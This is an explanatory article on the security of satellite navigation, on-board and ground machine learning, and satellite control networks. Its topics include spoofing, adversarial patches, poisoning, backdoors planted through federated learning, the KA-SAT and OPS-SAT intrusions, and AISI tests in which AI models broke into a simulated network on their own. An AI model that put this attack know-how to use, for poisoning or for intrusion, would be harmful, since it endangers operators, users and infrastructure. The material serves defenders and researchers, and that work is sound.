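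An alarm for a missing antenna signal would have been enough to protect the Royal Majesty but not the yacht in the Mediterranean, because the yacht's receiver was getting strong and apparently healthy signals.

### Authenticating the signals

Galileo has offered authentication to civilian users since 2025. A satellite calculates a short code from its navigation message and a secret key, sends the code with the message, and broadcasts the key a little later. The receiver then checks that the key is genuine and produces the same code. A forger doesn't know the key in time to calculate codes for a false message. Anyone can produce a valid code once the key is public, so the receiver needs its own roughly correct clock to confirm that the code arrived before then.

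This protects the contents of the message but not its time of arrival, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. An attacker can therefore replay genuine signals with different delays and leave every code valid. Delays can only lengthen the measured distances, and the false set in the table shortened one by 300 metres, so the attacker can add 300 metres to all three, changing −300, 0 and +300 into 0, 300 and 600. The ship still appears 300 metres too far east, the residual is zero, and the extra 300 metres look like a clock error of one microsecond.

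A good independent clock could detect that timing error, though a cheap one drifts too much. Replaying all the satellites' signals together would give every receiver in range the position of the attacker's own antenna, and delaying each signal separately is much harder. Authentication therefore makes spoofing considerably more difficult but does not rule it out, and it does not protect against jamming.

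Airliners will not benefit from authenticated satellite-navigation signals soon. According to RNTF's *ICAO Cites Threats to Civil Aircraft fm GNSS Disruption* (2026), GPS is currently the only satellite-navigation system authorized for commercial aircraft. Alnadaf, in *Global Navigation Satellite Systems Radio Frequency Interference (GNSS RFI)*, reports that ICAO's roadmap places authenticated signals at 2030 or later, and adds that no single solution works in all cases. Until then, ICAO wants states to keep enough conventional radio beacons on the ground as a backup.

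### Inertial and visual navigation

False radio signals cannot affect inertial sensors. IATA recommends that crews compare the satellite position with inertial navigation, radio beacons and whatever they can see. The comparison quickly reveals a sudden jump, but a slow shift can be indistinguishable from the inertial system's error. A typical airliner system drifts by about one nautical mile an hour, or roughly half a metre a second. If a spoofer moved the satellite position at that speed, the difference would reach about 300 metres after ten minutes and still look like ordinary drift.

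Many navigation systems also use satellite positions to correct the inertial ones. This keeps both accurate in normal use, but a false satellite position can corrupt the inertial backup. Researchers exploited this kind of fusion in a 2020 study of Baidu's Apollo driving software, which combines satellite, inertial and LiDAR positions. In replays of recorded drives, they applied false satellite positions when the software was less certain of its other sensors. With well-chosen settings, the attack pushed the simulated car off the road within two minutes in at least 97% of attempts. On a real road, the car's movement would have changed its LiDAR readings, which the replays did not reproduce.

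A safer design would keep one inertial estimate that never receives satellite corrections. Its errors would grow over time, so it could not guide a long voyage, but it would limit how far and how fast a spoofer could shift the reported position unnoticed.

Visual navigation compares camera images with a map or with earlier images. False satellite signals do not change the camera images, and position errors do not build up as long as the camera recognizes landmarks. Over open sea, in cloud or in the dark, it may not find any. If the system uses the satellite position to choose which part of the map to search, spoofing can also make it search the wrong part. If the matching relies on a neural network, attacks on cameras also become possible, but an attacker would have to combine them with spoofing so that both gave the same false position.

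### Learned spoofing detectors

Developers also train models to recognize spoofing from signal features such as strength and small distortions. In tests, these models often detect nearly all recorded attacks. Those results may be a poor guide to the models' usefulness in service, because attacks are rare on most flights.

Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms at the rate in Faqir's data, 0.21 spoofing reports per 1,000 flights. At that rate, 21 of every 100,000 flights would be spoofed. A detector that caught 99% of spoofed flights and raised a false alarm on 1% of the others would raise about 21 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be wrong. If spoofing were 50 times as common as reports suggest, it would raise about 1,040 correct alarms and 990 false ones. The detector could therefore be more useful on a route through the eastern Mediterranean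 than over the Atlantic, where spoofing is rarer.

The 99% figure is also likely to fall once attackers know about the detector. A model learns from the attacks its developers recorded, and an attacker can adjust the strength and timing of the false signals until a copy of the detector accepts them.

The direction a signal comes from is harder to disguise. Genuine signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, while those from a single spoofer arrive from one direction. A receiver with several antennas can measure this difference without machine learning, and Alnadaf includes better antennas among the measures that should be used together. To pass that check, an attacker would need closely synchronized transmitters in several directions, which is much harder to arrange against a moving ship or aircraft than a single hidden device.

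## Attacks on machine learning in satellites and satellite imagery

The false signals described in the previous section mislead receivers on Earth but do not affect the satellites. Some satellites now carry machine learning models, and people on the ground use other models to analyse the data satellites send back. Researchers have attacked both kinds of model, though none of the experiments below targeted a satellite in service.

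### What learned models do in orbit

Most uses of machine learning in satellites are still limited to simulations and testbeds, and most of the models that have flown analyse images. A satellite can photograph far more than it can transmit, so a model that discards cloudy images saves time on the radio link. The European Space Agency's Φ-Sat-1, launched in 2020, did this. CogniSAT-6, launched in 2024, detects ships and can use those detections to control where it points. A few satellites have also trained models in orbit. OPS-SAT, another European satellite, retrained one on live flight data, and in 2025 the company Starcloud trained a small language model on a data-centre chip.

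In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026), from Caltech and the Aerospace Corporation, list these missions and describe one of their own, in which a learned model controlled where a satellite pointed. The satellite was about the size of a shoebox and had a heat-sensing camera. The team sent up labels marking the Moon in 40 of the satellite's images, and it trained a model on them in about 13 minutes. The model then located the Moon in live images, and the satellite turned to centre it.

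This took several attempts. The software crashed in the first, and the filter that smoothed the Moon's position went wrong in the second. In later runs the satellite kept swinging past the Moon, partly because somebody had mistakenly set the control gain to 2. The satellite therefore corrected every error by twice the right amount, using images that were already out of date.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let e be the pointing error in pixels and k the gain, and suppose each correction uses an image one step old:

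e(next) = e(now) − k × e(one step ago).

With a gain of 2, an initial error of 10 pixels goes 10, 10, −10, −30, −10, 50, and the swings keep growing. With a gain of 1, it goes 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and repeats forever. With a gain of ½, the swings die away. The team reduced the gain to 1 and then to ½, and also used more recent images. The average error in the last two runs was 7 and 14 pixels, compared with 580 in one earlier run.

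### Sabotage inside NASA's flight software

An attacker could deliberately introduce a bad training setting. Thummala and colleagues tested this in 2024 in a simulation built on NASA's Core Flight System and OnAIR, a NASA platform for AI experiments. Core Flight System has flown on missions such as the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. They trained a model to predict changes in a vehicle's velocity, using sensor data from a suborbital flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket. Their malware then raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and retrained the model.

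Too high a learning rate has much the same effect as too high a gain. In the simplest case, each training step multiplies a parameter's error by

1 − ηh,

where η is the learning rate and h measures how steeply the loss curves. If h is 10, a rate of 0.001 multiplies the error by 0.99, so it slowly shrinks. A rate of 0.5 multiplies it by −4. After 20 steps the error is about a trillion times as large, and its square has grown by a factor of about 10²⁴.

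The mean squared error rose from almost zero at a learning rate of 0.001 to as much as 8.8 × 10²⁵ after the attack. However, the unattacked model also failed at high learning rates, with an error of about 3 × 10²² at a rate of only 0.05. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning rates than about attackers. Errors this large are also easy to catch, since any check that the predicted velocity was physically possible would expose them.

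The second attack used footage from the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. A crater detector stood in for the rover's own landing system, and malware added noise to each frame before the detector received it. The malware replaced each pixel's brightness x with a random number with mean x and standard deviation √x, so a pixel of brightness 100 typically changed by about 10. The detector stopped finding craters it had previously identified with more than 50% confidence.

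This noise was random and did not exploit the detector's weights, so a failing camera might do similar damage. Both attacks also needed malware or write access on board, and an attacker with that access has simpler options.

### Misjudging the distance to another satellite

A spacecraft that docks with or repairs another must know the other's position and orientation, which a neural network can estimate from a camera image. Wang, Aouf and colleagues from City St George's, University of London, and the European Space Agency attacked such a network with the fast gradient sign method in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023).

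The researchers simulated a spacecraft approaching the satellite Jason-1 from 60 metres away and stopping 10 metres from it. Without an attack, the network's average error was 0.49 metres in position and 0.68 degrees in orientation. They then altered between 5 and 20 consecutive images, starting at different distances, and counted the attack as successful if the spacecraft missed its stopping point by more than a metre.

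Attacks at close range worked best. The simulated spacecraft moved at most a metre per image, so an attack on 15 images left it about 35 metres to recover if the attack began at 60 metres, but only about 5 metres if it began at 30.

The effect of the attack's strength was less regular. The researchers changed each pixel by up to 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Altering 15 images from 30 metres caused a miss at 0.05, 0.3 and 0.5, but not at 0.1. A stronger attack would normally do at least as much harm, so the results do not give a reliable threshold for danger.

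The simulation also made the attack easier than it might be in orbit. It calculated each new position directly from the latest estimate, whereas the Moon-tracking satellite used a filter that weighed each measurement against the predicted motion. The attacker knew the network's inner workings and could edit images between the camera and the network. A pattern painted on the other satellite would not require that access, but the team did not test one.

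Their detector identifies attacks from how the network reached its estimate. For each of the network's nine outputs, it calculates how much each of 1,000 internal features contributed. A second network, trained on 24,000 normal and attacked examples, then classifies this set of contributions as normal or attacked.

In simulated approaches, the detector classified 99.21% of images correctly on average. Its accuracy was lowest against the weakest attack, at about 97% on two of three flight paths, but that attack had never caused a miss. Average accuracy was 96.29% on photographs of a model one-ninth the size of Jason-1, taken with sensor noise and varied lighting.

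The laboratory test used a scale model, which is still far from a docking in orbit, although Research Plus calls it "real-world validation" in a case study of the project. At 99.21% accuracy, the detector would misclassify about 20 images in an approach of 2,500, and the figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. In the simulation, the detector faced the same type of attack it had trained on. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for images that misled both networks.

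Sunlight can disrupt satellite images without any attacker. The camera on the Moon-tracking satellite produced images with streaks, which Lupu and colleagues think appeared when the Sun crossed the camera's view. A detector that mistook such streaks for an attack could abort a safe docking.

### Patterns for a camera overhead

An attacker can mislead the analysis of satellite images without access to the satellite by altering what it photographs. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites research on such deception going back to 2018. In one of the studies, *Physical adversarial attacks on an aerial imagery object detector* (2022), Du and colleagues printed adversarial patches and placed them on or around real cars. The patches made an object detector much less likely to find the cars in photographs taken from above.

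The researchers took their pictures from much closer than orbit, and distance matters a great deal for a patch. The table shows how many pixels a 4.5 m × 1.8 m car and a 1.2 m × 1.2 m patch on its roof each cover.

| Width of ground per pixel | Pixels on the car | Pixels on the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm (a low-flying drone) | 20,250 | 3,600 |
| 30 cm (a very sharp commercial satellite) | 90 | 16 |
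| 10 m (a satellite that maps farmland) | less than 1 | less than 1 |

With 16 pixels, most of the printed detail blurs into a few patches of colour, so results from a drone or a tall building do not necessarily apply to satellites. Large objects give an attacker more room. An airliner 40 metres long spans about 130 pixels in the sharper satellite's images. Adhikari and colleagues reported in 2020 that a patch covering a small part of a large military object could hide the whole object from a detector.

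Many imaging satellites pass over a place at nearly the same local time on every visit, so the angle of the sunlight changes mainly with the seasons. This helps an attacker, who can design a pattern for mid-morning light and ignore dusk. Clouds, haze and snow remain unpredictable, and they also hide real objects when there is no attack.

Repeated visits favour the defender when an attacker wants to hide something permanently, because the pattern has to work every time, as it does against a car that stores the stop signs it detects. A pattern with an independent 80% chance of working on each visit has only about an 11% chance of working on all of ten visits. The defender can also order a radar image, in which printed colours make little difference. Neither repeated visits nor radar images ordered later help if the attacker only needs to hide something for one visit.

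### Recognizing a satellite by its radio

Some older satellites send messages without cryptographic protection, so a ground station cannot easily tell a genuine message from a forgery. One remedy is to identify the transmitter by the "fingerprint" that tiny imperfections in its hardware leave in its signal. A machine learning model on the ground compares each message's fingerprint with a stored example and rejects the message if the two fingerprints differ too much.

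*Sticky Fingers* (2024) tested whether jamming could defeat SatIQ, a model that identifies transmitters on the Iridium communication satellites by their radio fingerprints. With random noise, disrupting the fingerprint took about as much power as disrupting the message itself, or slightly more. This suggests that fingerprinting did not make the system easier to jam.

In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) overturned this result by searching for the jamming signal that would change the fingerprint most. Random noise had needed about half the power of the satellite's signal at the receiver to make the model reject 50% of genuine messages. The designed signal needed between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth. The gap between random and chosen changes seen in images therefore also appears in radio signals. The designed signal did not have to match the content of each message, so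 an attacker could prepare it in advance, but would have to send it at the right moment.

The team also poisoned the stored examples. In their tests, the system replaced an example whenever a new message was similar enough to accept but different enough to suggest a change:

update threshold < difference < acceptance threshold.

Such updates can keep a system accurate if a genuine transmitter's hardware changes with age. But an attacker can supply a series of messages, each a little closer to the fingerprint of their own radio, until the system accepts that radio as the satellite. The system then usually rejects the real satellite, which would alert the operator. Making the system accept both transmitters was harder, and failed when the acceptance threshold was strict.

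Forging a fingerprint directly was less successful. The researchers trained a network to cancel out the imperfections of the attacker's radio. They measured the result by the equal error rate, which is the system's error rate at the threshold where its false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. Random guessing would give 50%. The forgery raised the rate from 26% to 40% in good radio conditions but left it at about 26% in poor conditions.

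These were laboratory tests with real radios, connected by cable through a device that imitates the path through the air. For jamming and poisoning, the attacker also knew the model's parameters, and poisoning required a way to get false messages into the system. Smailes and colleagues suggest that operators choose when to update the examples, so that a sender cannot trigger a change. They also turned part of their forgery network into a detector. Its error rate was 0.4% against the type of radio it had trained on, but 15.9% against recordings from an unfamiliar type, for which SatIQ's error rate was 7.7%.

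### What the Ben-Gurion risk scores mean

Shigol and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University, presented their risk assessment at the SpaceSec workshop in February 2026. They scored five uses of machine learning: avoiding jammed channels, shaping radio beams, allocating frequencies, spotting interference in network traffic and detecting faults in telemetry. They took the descriptions of these uses from published studies rather than from inspecting working satellites.

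Poisoning and evasion (altering a model's input to cause an error) were among the main threats in all five. Attacks on integrity, the category that includes both, had the highest scores overall. The most frequent single threat was a form of poisoning by an attacker who can query the model but not see inside it, with an average score of 8.42. The corresponding form of evasion averaged 7.99. For network traffic, however, attacks that extract private data scored slightly higher on average than attacks on integrity (8.41 compared with 8.34).

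Part of each score depends on how easily an attacker can reach the model. The team gave user equipment a weight of 1.0, ground systems 0.7, a satellite's payload 0.4, and its bus (which supplies power, pointing and communications) 0.1. They also gave government satellites a lower weight than private ones. These weights are expert judgements, not absolute or relative probabilities that an attack will succeed.

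When the researchers varied the weights, for example by making the differences between orbits larger or smaller, poisoning and other integrity attacks still ranked first. That makes the order more credible, but not the individual scores, and a gap as small as the one between 8.42 and 7.99 may mean nothing. The weight for the bus can also mislead, because if developers train a model on the ground and then load it onto the bus, an attacker may only need to reach the computers on the ground.

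Engineers can use beam tests to estimate how often radiation will disrupt hardware, but not how often somebody will try to poison a machine learning model. Before the Moon-tracking mission, the Aerospace Corporation exposed several models of storage drive to a proton beam. For the drive it chose, it expected radiation to interrupt operation about once every two years in a similar orbit, and put the chance of permanent failure within two years at about 10%. An engineer can use those figures to decide how many spares to fly.

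### A flipped bit and a poisoned model

Radiation can also flip a single bit in memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In a neural network, the damage depends on which bit flips. Computers often store a parameter such as 0.5 in 32 bits. Flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which is harmless, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can ruin the network's output.

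Spacecraft designers often protect against such flips with three copies and a majority vote. If each copy independently gives a wrong answer with probability p, the vote can go wrong only when at least two copies do, which has a probability of

3p² − 2p³.

For p = 1/1,000, that is about 3 in a million, so voting makes errors more than 300 times rarer.

If the operator runs three copies of a poisoned model and compares their answers by vote, an input that triggers the hidden behaviour makes all three give the same wrong answer, so no alarm sounds. This is a common-cause failure, so more copies would not help. Three different models would be better, but only if they were not trained on the same poisoned data.

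Other protections against radiation have the same limit. The Moon-tracking satellite stored a checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, for each file, so that a later mismatch would reveal a change. The team found no mismatches after six and twelve months, although the drive had been switched on for only about 45 hours in its first year. A model that was already poisoned when it arrived would also pass this check, because its checksum would be calculated from the poisoned file.

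| Protection | Random flip in one copy | Model poisoned before upload |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies and a vote | Corrects the error | All three agree on the wrong answer |
| Checksum | Detects the change in a stored file | Finds nothing wrong |
| Digital signature | Detects the change if the satellite checks again | Finds nothing wrong if the operator signed the model |
| Return to an older model | Restores the file | Works if the older model is clean and somebody notices the problem |
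| Simple fallback rules | Help if the output is clearly wrong | Help if the output is clearly wrong |

Voting also increases power use. A small satellite typically has 10 to 50 watts for computing, according to *Satellite Intelligence* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Three computers running at 15 watts each, the setting used on the Moon-tracking satellite, would use 45 watts, near the top of that range.

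### Learning shared between satellites

Developers have proposed constellations in which each satellite trains on its own images and shares only the resulting changes to a common model, a method called federated learning. This saves transmission time, but it gives every satellite some influence over the others. *On-Orbit Space AI* (Wang, 2026), a survey of such methods, warns that one compromised participant can plant a backdoor in the common model while the model stays accurate on its normal task.

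In the basic method, a coordinator averages the changes Δ from N satellites and adds the result to the old model:

new model = old model + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N.

An attacker who controls one satellite can multiply the change they want by the number of satellites, which cancels the division used in averaging. If nine satellites each submit an increase of 0.1 to a parameter and the tenth submits an increase of 10, the average increase is 1.09, more than ten times what each of the other nine submitted.

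The median of the ten proposals is still 0.1. Wang recommends such robust methods against both faults and attacks, since a radiation hit can produce a similar outlier. But an attacker can keep each change within the normal range and repeat it over many rounds. A strict filter may also reject uncompromised satellites, because one that photographs mostly polar ice will produce different changes from one that photographs forests.

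Privacy protection can make the filtering harder, because some schemes reveal only the sum of all the satellites' changes, which hides an outlier. Digital signatures don't solve the problem, since a compromised satellite can sign its changes with a valid key. Li, Novruzov and colleagues (2026) write in *AegisSat* that security frameworks based on trusted hardware have not yet addressed poisoning across hundreds of satellites.

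### Updates, rollback and fallback rules

*AegisSat* protects updates to a single satellite. The operator signs each new model with a secret key, and the satellite installs it only if the signature is valid. If an update fails, the satellite returns to a "golden image", a tested version in protected memory. The researchers tested the update process on a development board, with a program simulating the ground station. Installing a very small neural network took about half a second. They did not test a radio link or the effects of radiation.

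A signature proves who approved a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the training data was clean. Operators therefore also have to protect the data and test the model before signing it.

Models trained in orbit can also be poisoned through the labels sent up to them. Lupu and colleagues uploaded 172 kilobytes of labels instead of 6.5 megabytes of model parameters. On a slow command link of 10,000 bits per second, for example, the labels would take a little over two minutes and the parameters almost an hour and a half. But the team trained on 30 of its 40 images, so a single poisoned label would have made up more than 3% of the training labels.

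If a satellite allows rollback to any old version with a valid signature, an attacker can reinstall one with a known weakness. The satellite can refuse versions with lower numbers, but the operator then needs another way to restore a working version, such as the golden image. Restoring that image may discard everything the model has learned in orbit.

Lin and colleagues also estimate that a satellite in low orbit can contact a given ground station only a few times a day, for up to about ten minutes each time. With four evenly spaced contact windows, an operator who discovered a poisoned model just after one closed would have to wait almost six hours to remove it. Wang therefore recommends trying an update on a few satellites first, and letting satellites return to a safe version automatically if their performance drops. The automatic return may not protect against a backdoor, which may have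 no measurable effect until its trigger appears.

Shigol and colleagues also recommend simple rules that take over when a model behaves abnormally. A spacecraft that can move only a metre between two images should reject an estimate that jumps by five metres, and hold its position or back away. Such a rule needs very little power and works whether the cause is glare, a flipped bit or an attack. It would miss an error that grew by a few centimetres per image, and an attacker who only wanted to prevent the docking could trigger it.

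Limits on power can protect a satellite from both programming mistakes and malware. When Lupu's team tested training on a ground copy of their computer, it lost power after about 30 seconds because the chip briefly drew more current than the satellite could supply. They fixed this by lowering its power setting from 20 to 15 watts. Thummala and colleagues point out that an attacker could use malware to drain a spacecraft's power by making a model train for much longer than it should. On the Moon-tracking satellite, a separate flight computer controls the power to the AI computer and typically leaves it on for less than an hour, so neither a programming mistake nor malware confined to the AI computer could keep it running until the battery was empty.

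## Break-ins to satellite control and ground networks

Some attackers break into the computers that run a satellite instead of attacking the AI models on board. Most of those computers are on Earth, in the ground segment, which consists of stations, networks and control centres. In 2022, intruders in one ground network disabled tens of thousands of internet modems across Europe. In 2023, researchers took over some functions of a satellite in orbit, with its owner's permission. Neither group attacked an AI model, but AI systems rely on the same kinds of links and images.

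### How a command reaches a satellite

An operator at the control centre selects a command, for example to turn the satellite or take a picture. Software puts the command into a format the satellite can read and sends it over a network to a ground station, whose antenna transmits it when the satellite is in view. A decoder on the satellite reads the command and passes it to the computer that carries it out.

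The satellite can check where a command came from if it shares a secret key with the control centre. For each command m, the control centre uses the key K and a running number n to calculate a short code, called a tag:

tag = MAC(K, n, m).

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag calculated from a command, its running number and a secret key. The satellite repeats the calculation and obeys only if the tags match and the running number is higher than in the last command it accepted. An attacker without the key has to guess the tag, and each guess at a 128-bit tag has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of being right. The running number prevents an attacker from reusing a recorded command.

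Some satellites obey any command in the right format, without checking who sent it. Others require a valid tag made with a secret key, but equipment at the control centre may add this tag to whatever arrives from the internal network, so an intruder on that network doesn't need the key. The tag shows only who sent a command, so the satellite still needs rules about what each sender may do, particularly if several teams share it.

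### The attack on KA-SAT

KA-SAT is a communications satellite with more than 100,000 broadband customers in Europe and the Middle East. In February 2022, the US company Viasat owned it, and Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, ran its ground network.

The intruders got in through a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect to an internal network from outside. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports a later talk by Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca. At about 5 pm on 23 February, the intruders logged in to a management centre in Turin after several failed attempts. From there they moved to the part of the network that manages customers' modems.

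According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruders then sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer join the network. Large numbers went offline over about 45 minutes, starting around 04:15 UTC on 24 February. Colaluca put the total at 40,000 to 45,000. Viasat found no damage to the modems' electronics and no sign that the intruders had affected the satellite.

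Independent breakdowns would never look like this. Suppose a network has 100,000 modems and each breaks down once in ten years (87,600 hours) on average. The expected number of breakdowns in 45 minutes is

100,000 × 0.75 / 87,600 ≈ 0.9.

The intruders also flooded the network with traffic from modems in Ukraine. Viasat first recorded the flood at 03:02 UTC, before most of the modems disappeared. Whenever staff forced some of the malicious modems offline, others took their place. The flood kept customers from reconnecting, and Colaluca called it a second attack. After Viasat found a way to stop it, the intruders switched to targeting specific terminals.

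Viasat's accounts differ on two points. In 2022 the company blamed a misconfigured VPN device, but in 2023 Colaluca said Viasat still did not know how the intruders had first got into the VPN. The company also said in 2022 that it had no evidence they had used the normal process for updating modem software, while Colaluca described them reaching a server that delivered those updates. Aerospace America compared Viasat's overview with two independent investigations and found that the intruders entered through the VPN in all three accounts.

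Outside Ukraine, the attack affected 5,800 Enercon wind turbines in Germany. The Record says the turbines malfunctioned, but the German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022) mentions only disruptions to maintenance in the wind energy sector. Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service.

On 10 May 2022, the European Union, Germany and the United States publicly blamed Russia for the attack. The EU declaration states that the attack came an hour before the invasion of Ukraine and helped the invasion. Norway joined the declaration the next day and printed it in Utenriksdepartementet's *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022). According to Agence Europe's *EU condemns Russian attack on Ukrainian satellites on 24 February* (2022), the EU had never before attributed a cyberattack to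 the Russian state. The American statement, *Attribution of Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* (Blinken, 2022), condemned a wider series of Russian cyberattacks.

When a break-in cuts a satellite link, an AI system that relies on the link first stops receiving data, just as it would if an antenna broke. A model that predicts turbine faults from remote readings, for example, can make no new predictions, and the turbines have to run safely without it. A designer who has planned for a lost link has therefore already dealt with much of the problem.

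A backup may have to last for weeks rather than the few hours a designer might plan for, since Viasat was still supplying replacement modems almost five weeks after the attack. A second modem on the same network would be a poor backup, because one intruder could disable both. Viasat's government and mobile customers used the same satellite but kept their service, because Viasat managed their part of the network separately. A useful backup can therefore share the satellite, but its ground network needs to be managed separately.

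### Altered images from OPS-SAT

OPS-SAT was a small European Space Agency (ESA) satellite on which outside teams could test new software. In 2023, ESA let four researchers from the French defence and technology company Thales attack it in orbit.

ESA (2023) explains that the team uploaded software that looked harmless but contained a weakness. They later exploited it to reach the satellite's control layer, which was off limits to experimenters. They replaced a camera image and turned the satellite away from its intended direction. Thales (2023) adds that the team could mask chosen areas in the satellite's images and hide their activity.

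The researchers had permission to upload software, so checking the sender would not have stopped them. The barrier between an experimenter's program and the rest of the satellite failed.

Thales announced that it had seized control of the satellite, while ESA emphasizes that it knew the plan in advance and kept control throughout. The team also had inside information about OPS-SAT and could practise on an identical copy on the ground. No other ESA satellite lets outsiders run software on board, and ESA has since closed this route. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that an intruder can falsify images on a real satellite, but weak evidence of how easily a stranger could do it on another one.

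A falsified image is a worse problem for an AI system than a lost link. Suppose a model searches satellite pictures for ships, and an intruder edits a picture to show empty water in place of a harbour. The model would correctly find no ships in the picture, so retraining it would not help. A fallback designed for lost data would not start, because no data is missing.

The docking experiment in the previous section assumed an attacker who could edit images between the camera and the neural network. The Thales team had roughly that kind of access on OPS-SAT.

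The camera's electronics can defend against tampering by digitally signing each image before any other software handles it, so that later changes invalidate the signature. This fails if the signing software runs in a layer the intruder controls, because the satellite would then sign the false image. Comparing the image with one from a separately operated satellite is slower but does not depend on the first satellite's software.

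### What studies of satellite firmware found

*Temporal Risk on Satellites* (Liu and Sun, 2026) summarizes studies of firmware, the software built into a device, from satellites in orbit. Some of the satellites had no access control and no protection on the channel that receives commands, and the firmware also contained several software defects. The paper does not give the share of satellites with these problems, and a few samples could not establish that share for the thousands now in orbit.

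Operators of unprotected satellites rely on attackers not knowing the command format and not having an antenna. Antennas have become easier to access because companies now rent out time on ground stations. An attacker who learned the format could try to use a rented station, although the rental company might check its customers.

Researchers have begun to test sandboxes that confine each program on a small satellite to its own part of the computer. A working sandbox would address the weakness in the OPS-SAT demonstration and would also contain an accidental crash in an experimental program. It would not have helped in the KA-SAT attack, because the intruders used the network's own management tools.

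Some attacks do not require a break-in. Liu and Sun analyse STARMELT, a proposed attack in which ordinary-looking internet traffic keeps a satellite's radio working hard while the satellite is in the Earth's shadow and running on its battery. Every message is valid, so authentication does not stop it. In sunlight, the solar panels would normally cover the extra power. Engineers who calculate battery life from average traffic may therefore underestimate what an attacker can do by choosing when to send traffic.

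### AI models as intruders

Finding a way through an unfamiliar network takes skill and patience, and AI models can now do much of this work for an intruder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this ability on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

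The network had separate corporate, management and research zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The models began on a machine that could reach the network but had no account on it. Their goal was to obtain the stored password data of the main administrator in the research zone. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median time and cost of a run.

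| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the run counts and adds that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which doesn't prove that it always succeeds but is strong evidence against a low success rate. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would manage twelve in a row only about 5% of the time.

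The change has been fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network with weak defences, though it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a well-defended real network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI responded to alarms. One standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could skip breaking into its outer machines.

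That mistake is a flaw in the test, but a realistic one. In its first account, Viasat said intruders had entered a trusted network through a misconfigured VPN device, which is much the same kind of error.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which a model has to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the most difficult category.

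Criminals already use AI for break-ins. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, more persistently and at lower cost. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations."

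### From a company network to a ground segment

Much of a satellite's ground segment has the same parts as a company network, such as administrator accounts, servers, remote access for staff and zones with different levels of trust. The KA-SAT intruders spent most of the attack in that kind of environment. Colaluca said parts of the attack required a deep understanding of Viasat's network, while others took little skill because the intruders used tools already there. Zero Energy is good evidence that a model could do the less specialized work.

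AISI warns that few companies still keep all their systems on their own premises, as the simulated company did. This difference may matter less for a satellite control centre, which has reasons to keep its mission computers on site. The test did not cover operators who rent ground stations through the internet.

In Zero Energy, obtaining the administrator's password data was enough to win, but an attacker who did the same at a satellite control centre would have more to do before they could command the satellite. They would still have to find the right computer, learn a command format that may be unique to the satellite, get each command through any authentication equipment, and wait for the satellite to come into view. Controllers watching the telemetry might also notice a command they had not sent. None of these steps is impossible for a model, but AISI did not test them.

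The cost of $168 matters most to an attacker who can keep trying after failures. A method that works once in a hundred attempts has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 300, as calculated in the first section. At $168 each, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000, which many criminal groups could afford. The figure covers only the use of the model, not the work of choosing a target or reaching its network.

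Defenders change this calculation considerably. Suppose staff notice 2% of the failed attempts and block the attacker when they do. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being blocked is then about

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.34.

Even rather inattentive defenders would cut the attacker's chance of success from 95% to about a third. The lack of defenders is therefore probably the most important difference between the test and a well-run control centre. A control centre where nobody watches the office network at night would be more like the test.

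Safeguards may also protect less over time. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. AISI found that open-weight models lagged the leading ones by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 cyber tests and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautions that this finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

### Repairing a fault and removing an intruder

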